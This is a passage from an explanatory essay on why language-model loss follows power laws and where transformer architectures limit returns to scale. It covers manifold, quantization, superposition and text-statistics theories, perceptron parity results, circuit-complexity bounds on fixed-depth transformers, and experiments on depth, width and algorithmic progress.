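Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces. The speculative step is the choice of $d$. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of faces differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and age, so they lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. The number of independent directions along that surface is the data's intrinsic dimension. Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a trained network learns this surface and that extra parameters divide it into smaller cells.

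With $d = 50$ the exponent is 0.08. Halving the side of every cell would take $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as many parameters and cut the error 16-fold. The table shows smaller changes and includes only error above the floor.

| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in parameters | Increase in parameters that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 32% | 4-fold |
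| 20 | 0.2 | 63% | 32-fold |
| 50 | 0.08 | 83% | 5,800-fold |
| 90 | 0.044 | 90% | 5.9 million-fold |

This would explain why the power law continues over a wide range of sizes, because when $d$ is large, even a huge increase in parameters only slightly improves the resolution. It would also explain why different network designs often have similar exponents on the same data, as long as they learn much the same surface.

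Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial data. A "teacher" network with random settings computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. The students' errors gave $\alpha$, and the distances between neighbouring points in their final layer gave a separate estimate of $d$. The two estimates agreed well with $\alpha = 4/d$. In a harder test, the teacher added a function of three inputs to one of six. The exponent depended only on the six-input function, as it should if a student can learn the two parts separately.

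The theory fits language less well. The exponent of about 0.076 then known for language models implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Their method usually underestimates dimensions above about 20, so the real gap is probably wider. Within a single passage of text they found a dimension of only about 7, which suggests that no one number describes the surface. The theory allows error to fall faster than $N^{-4/d}$ when the function has simplifying structure, as in the test with added functions, so these measurements don't contradict it. But this also means that the theory gives only a minimum rate of improvement for language.

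Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. With $D$ training examples spread over a $d$-dimensional surface, the distance from a new example to the nearest old one shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, which again gives an exponent proportional to $1/d$. They also describe a regime in which one resource is fixed and the other grows far beyond it. The loss then approaches the limit set by the fixed resource, and the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data or the network's width, whatever the dataset. This exponent of one applies only to the part of the error that the growing resource can still remove.

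Their experiments confirmed this regime on several real datasets. Regrouping an image dataset's 100 categories into fewer, broader ones didn't change the data exponent, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. Both results fit the idea that the geometry of the inputs determines the exponent. But the relation $\alpha = 4/d$ held clearly only for teacher and student networks and was "less clear" on standard image datasets. The theory also can't explain sudden learning, since every extra cell improves the approximation slightly.

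### Many thresholds, one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

Suppose each token needs exactly one quantum, and that the $k$-th most common quantum is the one needed with probability $p_k = c\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Let the average loss on a token be $b$ if the network lacks the quantum and $a$ if it has it. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of

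$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k.$$

For large $n$, an integral is a good approximation to the last sum:

$$\sum_{k>n}c\,k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx c\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{c}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

So the loss above the floor $a$ falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, a network with the ten most common quanta lacks the quantum needed for 5.8% of tokens. That share falls to 0.6% with a hundred quanta and 0.06% with a thousand.

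Every quantum in this model has a strict threshold, yet the total loss follows a smooth power law. After $n$ quanta, learning one more removes only about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining error. With $\alpha = 0.083$ and a million quanta already learned, that is less than one ten-millionth. On a task that requires that particular quantum, however, the model goes from failure to success. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence against thresholds in individual abilities. It is not evidence for them either, because the manifold account gives the same curve without thresholds.

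Adding up many small steps makes the curve smooth, but its power-law shape depends on the assumed frequencies of the quanta. If each quantum were half as common as the one before it, the remaining error would halve with every new quantum, and the curve would be exponential. Power-law frequencies are a plausible assumption for language, where word frequencies follow a power law known as Zipf's law.

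Michaud and colleagues suppose that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the parameter exponent is $\alpha$. For data, they suppose that a network needs to see a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_n$ examples of the $n$-th quantum, so $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the data exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the parameter exponent, which the manifold account doesn't predict. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies, but the results were too messy to show whether it holds.

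They also built a dataset to fit the assumptions. It mixed 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, though the exponents didn't all match. The theory predicted an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Its alternative "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another, predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, but it doesn't fully describe real scaling either.

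The test on real language is much weaker. For Pythia, a family of openly available language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent $\alpha$ of 0.083, which implies that the frequencies of quanta fall with a slope of $-1.083$. To find the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped together those whose prediction seemed to rely on the same parameters. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about $-1.24$, which they count as rough agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But $\alpha$ is the steepness of the slope minus one, so the measurement allows anything from about 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the error takes over 30 million times as many parameters at the low end of that range and about five times as many at the high end.

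Pythia's loss fell gradually over several model sizes on most tokens and suddenly on only some. The quanta model can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also treat quanta as independent, although a network would probably need to learn subtraction before long division.

### Crowded representations

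A language model represents each token as a list of $m$ numbers, where $m is the model's width. The list can be pictured as an arrow in $m$-dimensional space. At most $m$ arrows can all be at right angles to one another, but a model with a width of a few thousand must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, along with more abstract features. Its arrows must therefore overlap, which is called superposition, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

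*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a power law from this crowding. When there are far more than $m$ arrows of length one, at least one pair must have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ or more, and a good arrangement keeps most overlaps near that size. The resulting error is proportional to the square of the overlap, so it falls as $1/m$ and halves when the width doubles. At a width of $m$ = 1,000, the typical overlap is about 0.03 and its square is 0.001.

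Without superposition, a network could represent the $m$ most common features perfectly and ignore the rest. Its error would then be the total frequency of the ignored features, the same sum as in the quantization model. Liu and colleagues trained small networks on 10,240 artificial features and produced both arrangements by adjusting a training setting. When the networks ignored rare features, the loss followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did. When the networks represented all the features in superposition, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ whether the frequencies followed a power-law, exponential or linear curve. Only very uneven frequencies made the loss fall faster. Under strong superposition, the exponent therefore depends mostly on geometry and hardly at all on the data, which neither of the other two theories predicts.

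In four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that loss fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, where $m$ is the model's width. The average squared overlap between token vectors also fell roughly as $1/m$. This second finding is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because vectors pointing in random directions have the same average squared overlap. Superposition is also not the only explanation for an exponent near one, since Bahri and colleagues derive the same exponent for very wide networks trained on little data. Large language models are probably not in that regime, but the exponent alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

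To some extent, the theories also explain different exponents. The values of 0.076 and 0.083 come from fits that do not subtract an irreducible loss. A later fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla models does subtract one, and gives an exponent of about 0.35 for parameters. Chinchilla's parameter count grows as roughly the 2.5th power of width, so $1/m$ implies an exponent of 0.40, fairly close to the fitted value. In the manifold theory, an exponent of 0.35 would imply a dimension of about 11, much further from the measured 90 than the 53 implied by 0.076.

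The superposition account covers only the error from imperfect representation. It leaves out the error from the layers that process those representations, as well as the effects of the amount of data and training time. Liu and colleagues expect the processing error to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added layers instead of widening them.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

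A theory faces a stricter test when it must predict an exponent from the text itself, before anyone fits a learning curve. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do this for growth in data, using two measurements. They argue that a model with more data can use words further back in the text.

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise in that correlation is about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can detect the correlation only where it exceeds the noise, which is up to a distance of $n^* \approx D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
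- The next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With $n$ tokens of context, the uncertainty above its floor falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.

If a model quickly learns to use everything within the distance $n^*$, its loss above the floor is about $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, or $D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent | Increase in data that halves the error |
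|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 42-fold |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 136-fold |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and they nearly did. Of the theories covered here, this one has matched real text most precisely. Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained models to estimate $\gamma$, so the prediction doesn't come entirely from the text, but several kinds of model gave consistent values.

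The experiments were small. Even with the largest dataset, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The theory assumes a network deep enough to learn quickly within its usable context and doesn't cover the effect of the number of parameters.

Like the quantization model, this theory derives the power-law learning curve from power laws already present in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues report that other researchers have proved that the quantization mechanism works in a few simplified systems. But they report that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law learning curves on artificial data with no explicit power laws, such as random walks on graphs. Power laws in the data may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for a power-law learning curve.

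### Thresholds from connected concepts

The quantization model assumes that each skill has a threshold. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues try to derive one. They trained a small language model on an artificial language whose sentences attach properties to entities. Suppose the training text includes a man walking, a lawyer walking and a tall man, but never a tall lawyer. The model could still infer that a lawyer can be tall, because a chain of observed pairs connects "lawyer" to "tall" through "walking" and "man".

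Each observed pair is a link in a graph. When there are few links, the graph consists of many small clusters and most such inferences are impossible. At a critical number of links, one cluster begins to spread through a large part of the graph, which physicists call percolation. For $E$ entities and $K$ properties, this happens at about $\sqrt{EK}$ links. One class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold was only about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Beyond the threshold, the largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing, so the curve bends sharply but does not jump.

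The theory therefore predicts that the training needed to reach the threshold grows with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of properties, so four times as many properties should require twice as much training. The model's knowledge of which properties suit which entities did begin to improve at a point that scaled with $\sqrt{K}$. Its score then rose to 30–35%. Memorised pairs could have accounted for at most 20%, so the model was inferring pairs it had never seen.

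In the same experiment, the training needed before the model could put a jumbled sentence back in order grew as $K^{3/2}$, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent. So even in a language they designed themselves, the theory predicted the threshold for the underlying knowledge but not for a task that depends on it. They varied the amount of training but not the size of the network, and nobody has drawn the corresponding graph for a real ability of a real language model.

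### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take the power law as given and work out what it implies for tasks that need several skills at once. In their model, understanding a passage requires a random combination of skills, and multiple-choice questions test whether a system has understood it. They assume that the error rate on these questions closely follows the amount by which the loss exceeds its floor. On the Chinchilla fit, this excess roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold.

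If a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages and the passages are joined in pairs, it makes mistakes on at most 20% of the pairs. A model with half the loss makes mistakes on at most 10% of the pairs, so it handles pairs at least as well as the first model handled single passages. Each pair draws on twice as many skills, and because the skills are combined at random, the mistakes can't all be concentrated on a few kinds of combination. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to make this argument precise, and conclude that a tenfold scale-up gives a model the competence at pairs of skills that it previously had at single skills. Two further tenfold scale-ups extend that competence to groups of four and then eight.

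The number of skills that a model can combine at once is closer to ability than loss is, and it grows sublinearly, as about the 0.15th power of training compute. Each doubling takes a hundred times the compute, since parameters and data both grow tenfold. The number of possible combinations grows much faster. Ten thousand skills make about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion groups of four, more than any training text could cover. A model that handles a good share of those groups must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training.

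Arora and Goyal describe the improvement as "slow emergence", so their theory doesn't strictly predict sharp thresholds. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) gets a sharp transition by counting a system as able to do a task only once a path connects every pair of skills the task needs. Advanced skills build on simpler ones in this model, and the connections appear suddenly, as in percolation. Whether a skill-based theory predicts a threshold can therefore depend on how strictly it defines having a skill, and the dispute over emergent abilities in real models is partly about the same choice.

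Some indirect evidence suggests that real models acquire skills in a regular order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that the order in which skills appear during pretraining is stable across model families and can be predicted from the models' internal representations. The quantization model requires a common order, though the finding doesn't show that frequency determines it. The paper also notes that earlier researchers tested whether finished models can combine several language skills in new ways. Such tests are evidence about whether models can combine skills at all, but checking Arora and Goyal's doubling rule would require comparing models of several sizes.

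None of these theories derives usefulness from loss. Arora and Goyal come closest, since they model competence at answering questions about a passage, but they assume the link between that competence and the loss. In the quantization model, how often a skill helps to predict text determines both when a network learns it and how much the loss then falls. The model doesn't include how useful the skill is to anyone. Knowing an obscure sports result would lower the loss by the same amount as being able to find a flaw in a widely used encryption scheme, if each skill helped to predict one token in a billion.

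## Limits that an architecture sets at any size

The theories above mostly describe networks that keep improving as they grow, but sometimes a network's architecture keeps added size from helping much. An architecture may be unable to do a task at any size, or may need a size that grows exponentially with the length of the input. In other cases a network of modest size could do the task with the right parameters, but training doesn't find them. A shortage of data, or of wiring space in a brain, can also stop growth from helping, but an architectural limit remains even when both are plentiful.

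### Perceptrons and parity

The classic example is the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine from the late 1950s. It computes many simple yes-or-no features of a picture, multiplies each by a weight, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) defined the order of a task as the smallest number $k$ for which some perceptron can do the task with features that each depend on at most $k$ points of the picture. Recognising a convex shape has order at most 3, because a shape is convex unless it contains two points whose midpoint lies outside it.

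Parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on, is much harder. Take two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, and suppose each feature depends on only one of them. With weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ and threshold $\theta$, the perceptron must output 1 when either input is on alone, so $a_1 > \theta$ and $a_2 > \theta$. It must output 0 when both are off, so $\theta \ge 0$. Together these give $a_1 + a_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, so it wrongly outputs 1 when both are on. A feature that depends on both inputs solves the problem, since $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

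With three inputs, pairs are no longer enough. We need only consider features that check whether every input in some group is on, because combinations of these can reproduce any other feature of the same inputs. The table uses a threshold of zero.

| Inputs on | Single inputs (weight 1) | Pairs (weight −2) | Triple (weight 4) | Total without the triple | Total with the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
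| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | −3 | 1 |

Without the triple, no choice of weights can compute the parity of three inputs. Parity depends only on the number $m$ of inputs that are on, so if some weights work, their average over all relabellings of the inputs works too. After averaging, all single inputs share one weight and all pairs share another. Since $m$ inputs contain $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, the total is a quadratic in $m$. To compute parity, the total must rise, fall and rise again as $m$ goes from 0 to 3, but a quadratic changes direction at most once.

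Each added input requires another change of direction, so parity on $n$ inputs always needs a feature that depends on all $n$. Minsky and Papert proved this in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), and also showed that a perceptron with features of this kind needs one for every possible group of inputs. For 20 inputs, that means about a million features. If the weights continue the pattern in the table, the largest is 524,288 times the smallest.

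If a designer limits each feature to ten inputs, no number of features will compute the parity of eleven. Without that limit the task is possible, but the number of features doubles with every added input. For 20 inputs, a different design replaces a million features with a middle layer of 20 counting units. The first unit turns on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. When the units are given alternating weights of +1 and −1, their total is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are. Each counting unit still depends on all 20 inputs, as the theorem requires.

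Minsky and Papert found a similar contrast when the task was to tell whether a figure is in one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a perceptron needs features that each depend on many hundreds of squares. A procedure that traces the figure's boundaries one step at a time needs only about 27 bits of working memory. The perceptron has to compute all its features at once, though most are irrelevant to any particular picture, whereas a step-by-step procedure can use each result to choose what to compute next. Minsky and Papert also reported that perceptrons got rapidly worse as tasks became harder, and that making them larger or running them longer usually didn't help much.

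### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and then a small network processes the result at each position. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so only the layers have to run one after another. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of processing to produce each token, whether its input has ten tokens or 100,000.

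Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what shallow circuits of threshold gates can. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a set value, as the counting units for parity do. The circuits have a fixed depth, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length $n$. The tasks that such circuits can do form the class TC⁰. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each internal number in memory proportional to $\log n$, which is enough for one position to point to any other but too little to hold the whole input.

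TC⁰ circuits can compute parity, but they probably can't follow a long series of shuffles. Given five cups and a list of $n$ moves that each rearrange them, the task is to work out where every cup ends up. The order of the moves matters, so counting the moves of each type isn't enough. This is one of the hardest tasks in the class NC¹, in which a circuit's depth may grow with $\log n$. If TC⁰ circuits could do it for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be identical, and most computer scientists believe they aren't. Merrill and Sabharwal also list solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar, both of which lie outside TC⁰ unless the class is far more powerful than it seems.

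The theorem concerns exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs, so a transformer could still solve all the cases anyone needs. It also covers only a single pass through the layers, not a model that reads its own earlier output.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design, reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. It could in principle follow the cups through a list of any length, since it only has to remember the current arrangement. But an LSTM is much harder to train on the parallel hardware that made large language models possible, because each update depends on the previous one.

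### Depth, width and written steps

A small increase in depth lets a model track many more moves of the cups. The model can merge the first and second moves into a single rearrangement while it merges the third and fourth, and so on. Each round halves the list, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 moves to one rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can do this for $n$ moves with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves, and 80 layers, the number in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for 262,144.

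Extra width, meaning longer lists of numbers at each position, is a poor substitute for depth. If depth stays fixed and width grows only as a power of $n$, the transformer remains within TC⁰. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a fixed-depth transformer can therefore do the shuffling task only if its width grows faster than any power of the input length. For any one length, a wide enough network could in effect store the answer to every possible list of moves, but there are $60^n$ such lists, because each step has 60 possible moves.

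Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training finds these solutions. They trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 moves and recorded the longest list on which the best model of each shape was at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed, about 4.8 extra layers doubled that length, close to the 4 in the formula. With the depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven moves. On the fitted lines, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 can follow about 310 moves, while a six-layer model would need a width of roughly 700 trillion to do the same. That width is extrapolated from only four widths, between 128 and 1,024, but even with a large error, adding depth would still be far more effective than adding width.

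They also proved that a transformer whose depth grows with $\log n$ can tell whether a path connects two points in a network. For 128 points, 32 layers are enough, but the construction also needs about two million blank tokens as working space. Even with this depth and working space, a transformer probably can't do some tasks. For example, it can't solve linear equations unless a widely held conjecture about parallel computation is false.

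Writing down intermediate results is another way around fixed depth. Suppose a model writes out the arrangement of the cups after every move. Each new line depends only on the last arrangement and the next move, so there are 3,600 possible combinations however long the list of moves is, and a shallow network can learn them. The output serves as memory, and each new token gives the model another full pass through its layers. However, the number of written steps has to grow with the task. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if its written steps grow in proportion to $\log n$, whereas layers that grow in that proportion are enough to track the cups.

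### Which assumptions are still unproved

Unlike the perceptron theorems, the negative results about transformers depend on unproved assumptions. As of early December 2026, the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ still appears to be open, as does the more famous question of whether P equals NP. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved a related conjecture from 1979, VP ≠ VNP, as Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). That result concerns the arithmetic needed to evaluate polynomials and settles neither question.

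Proving that a task needs large circuits is extremely difficult. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the best results for general circuits on comparable tasks had shown only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the input size. An OpenAI paper from November contains an argument that the number must grow slightly faster. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require proving much faster growth, though for a weaker type of circuit.

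Even a trusted assumption of this kind may turn out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. The two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review of the results. So is the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who told AFP that he had never fully believed the hypothesis (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). If TC⁰ and NC¹ proved to be equal, the argument about the cups would fail. The argument about linear equations might still hold, because it needs only the weaker assumption that TC⁰ doesn't contain every task that an ordinary computer can do efficiently. The measured effects of depth and width wouldn't change either way.

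### Architectures that change the slope

An architecture can also allow a task but reduce how much performance improves with each increase in compute. Most changes to a network's design, however, only reduce the compute needed for training by a roughly constant factor, which shifts the learning curve sideways without changing its slope. That fits the theories in which the exponent depends on the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found little difference in slope between architectures, but also one on speech data in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

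Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above its floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extrapolating to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. If loss falls with compute as a power law with a different exponent for each architecture, the ratio keeps growing for as long as those power laws hold. One reason may be that an LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at each earlier token. This would put the LSTM at a growing disadvantage if, as Cagnetta and colleagues argue, much of the gain from scale comes from using words further back in the text.

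By contrast, removing four of the improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer barely changed its slope. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM on small models, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

These results complicate the idea of effective compute. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of about 3,360 at the scale of 2023 models:

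| Source of the gain | Estimated factor | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Dividing compute better between parameters and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| The other changes combined | 2.6 | No |

At very small scales, the same innovations combined may improve training efficiency by a factor of only about 20. So a decade of research helped people training small models much less than it helped large developers.

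The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers train the same improved type of transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which shows no progress. An estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year may therefore include gains that were possible only with larger computers.

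These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at about $10^{16}$ operations, compared with $1.3\times10^{22}$ for the 2023 estimate. Researchers have also put far more effort into finding good training settings for transformers than for LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The evidence supports the direction of the effect more strongly than the factor of 352.

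Newer methods may also depend on scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, V3's most helpful innovations work best at large scale.

This matters for the software-driven acceleration that Eth and Davidson describe, in which AI systems improve algorithms while hardware stays fixed. If the largest past gains appeared only as compute grew, the historical record overstates what research could achieve without that growth. Small experiments would also be a less reliable guide, since a method that improves faster with scale may look no better than existing methods, or even worse, at the size where researchers first test it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*,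 however, treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

### Layers that add little

Depth is very valuable for the cups, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found little sign that large language models use their later layers to build on the results of earlier ones. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network still affected the prediction of the current token, but it hardly affected the processing of later tokens. These layers seem to adjust the probabilities of the next token rather than produce results that the model uses again.

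If a model solved hard problems by building one result on another, it should rely more on its later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with maths problems of increasing difficulty and with questions that require a chain of facts. Neither difficulty nor the length of the chain made a visible difference. They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each layer of the larger model corresponded best to the layer at the same relative position in the smaller one, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

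The samples were small, with 20 problems for each level of difficulty and 10 in most of the other tests. Across 132 language models, deeper ones performed better even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for other measures of scale.

The measured return on depth is nevertheless modest. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the loss of DeepMind's Chinchilla models into terms for width, depth, data and the irreducible floor. The depth term fell as $1/\ell^{1.2 \pm 0.3}$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers, so doubling the depth roughly halves that part of the loss. They think this happens because most layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel, as in an average of $\ell$ independent noisy measurements, whose average squared error also falls as $1/\ell$. In the cups problem, by contrast, a few more layers double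 the length of the list that a model can handle. The fit averages over all tokens, though, and most probably don't need a long chain of computation, so it could miss a few that do.

Part of the problem may be how transformers combine layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and as the total grows, each addition changes it proportionally less. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links this growth to a fall in the share of layers that do useful work, from 0.75 in a 12-layer model to 0.53 in a 32-layer one, though the deeper model still has more useful layers in total. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that late layers also contribute little in most language models trained on protein sequences, so human text isn't the only cause. But in one of the protein models, ESM3, the least important layers were mainly the earliest ones. *Emergent Inverse-Depth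 Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that it was still unclear why so many layers behave alike, and investigates the attention operation as a possible cause.

Training also affects how a transformer uses its depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on maths problems alone, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. A transformer can therefore learn to use its depth in this way, even if ordinary pretraining mostly doesn't teach it to. In one version of the experiment, the models learned to predict only the answer to each question, not its wording. With this change, accuracy on arithmetic problems longer than those in training rose from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer, and from 36% to 63% for a model that reuses the same layers several times.

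Developers can't simply delete the later layers. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice test of knowledge but made the model worse at maths. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with missing layers are worse at writing out their reasoning, and that a realistic amount of further training doesn't fully repair the damage. Layers that only refine probabilities may still matter a great deal when one wrong token can spoil a long solution.

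### Do tools and written reasoning make the limits irrelevant?

Many people would object that this limit matters little in practice, because language models are now rarely used for a single pass. Leading models write long chains of reasoning, keep notes and run programs. A model that can write ten lines of code can follow the cups through a million moves almost perfectly. This is consistent with both theorems about transformers, because the limit applies to the network alone and not to a system that also includes notes and a computer. The objection seems mostly right for tasks that an ordinary computer can do quickly.

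But written reasoning takes a million sequential steps for a million moves, while the merging method needs only 20 rounds. Small chances of error also add up over that many steps, as in the earlier calculation of time horizons. A program avoids most of those errors, but only when the task has rules that someone can write down. A method that has to try all $2^{100}$ combinations remains impractical even with written reasoning or tools.

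A model also has to learn which steps to write. Csordás and colleagues note that people rarely spell out their arithmetic in papers, so training text contains few examples of some useful steps. A model could instead run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, which would let it do more serial work without putting it into words. This might help if models leave their depth unused because of their architecture. But if the cause is that pretraining mostly rewards adjusting probabilities, Csordás and colleagues expect it to fail unless the training changes too.

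For a task with many dependent steps, returns to size therefore depend heavily on which kind of size grows. Widening a network may improve results very little, while adding layers or inference compute can improve them a lot. In models that answer immediately, success on the cup task could stay nearly flat as parameters increase, even though letting the same models write down each arrangement before they answer could remove that limit without adding parameters. Someone who looked only at a plot of success against parameters could wrongly conclude that the task was out of reach.

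## Training experiments that measure prediction error

The most common way to measure returns to size in language models is to train a series of models that differ only in their parameters, training tokens or compute, measure each model's loss on unseen text rather than its performance on tasks, and fit a curve to the results. All the models follow the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, source of text and training procedure. If the curve is stable, a developer can predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. These experiments can establish a law for loss within one recipe, but not how useful a model with a given loss is or whether another recipe would have the same curve.

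### The 2020 power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in each of model size, dataset size and compute, as long as the other two were plentiful.

| Resource | Loss is proportional to | Loss left after a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
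|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $N^{-0.076}$ | 84% | about 9,100-fold |
| Training tokens | $D^{-0.095}$ | 80% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute, divided in the best way | $C^{-0.050}$ | 89% | about a million-fold |

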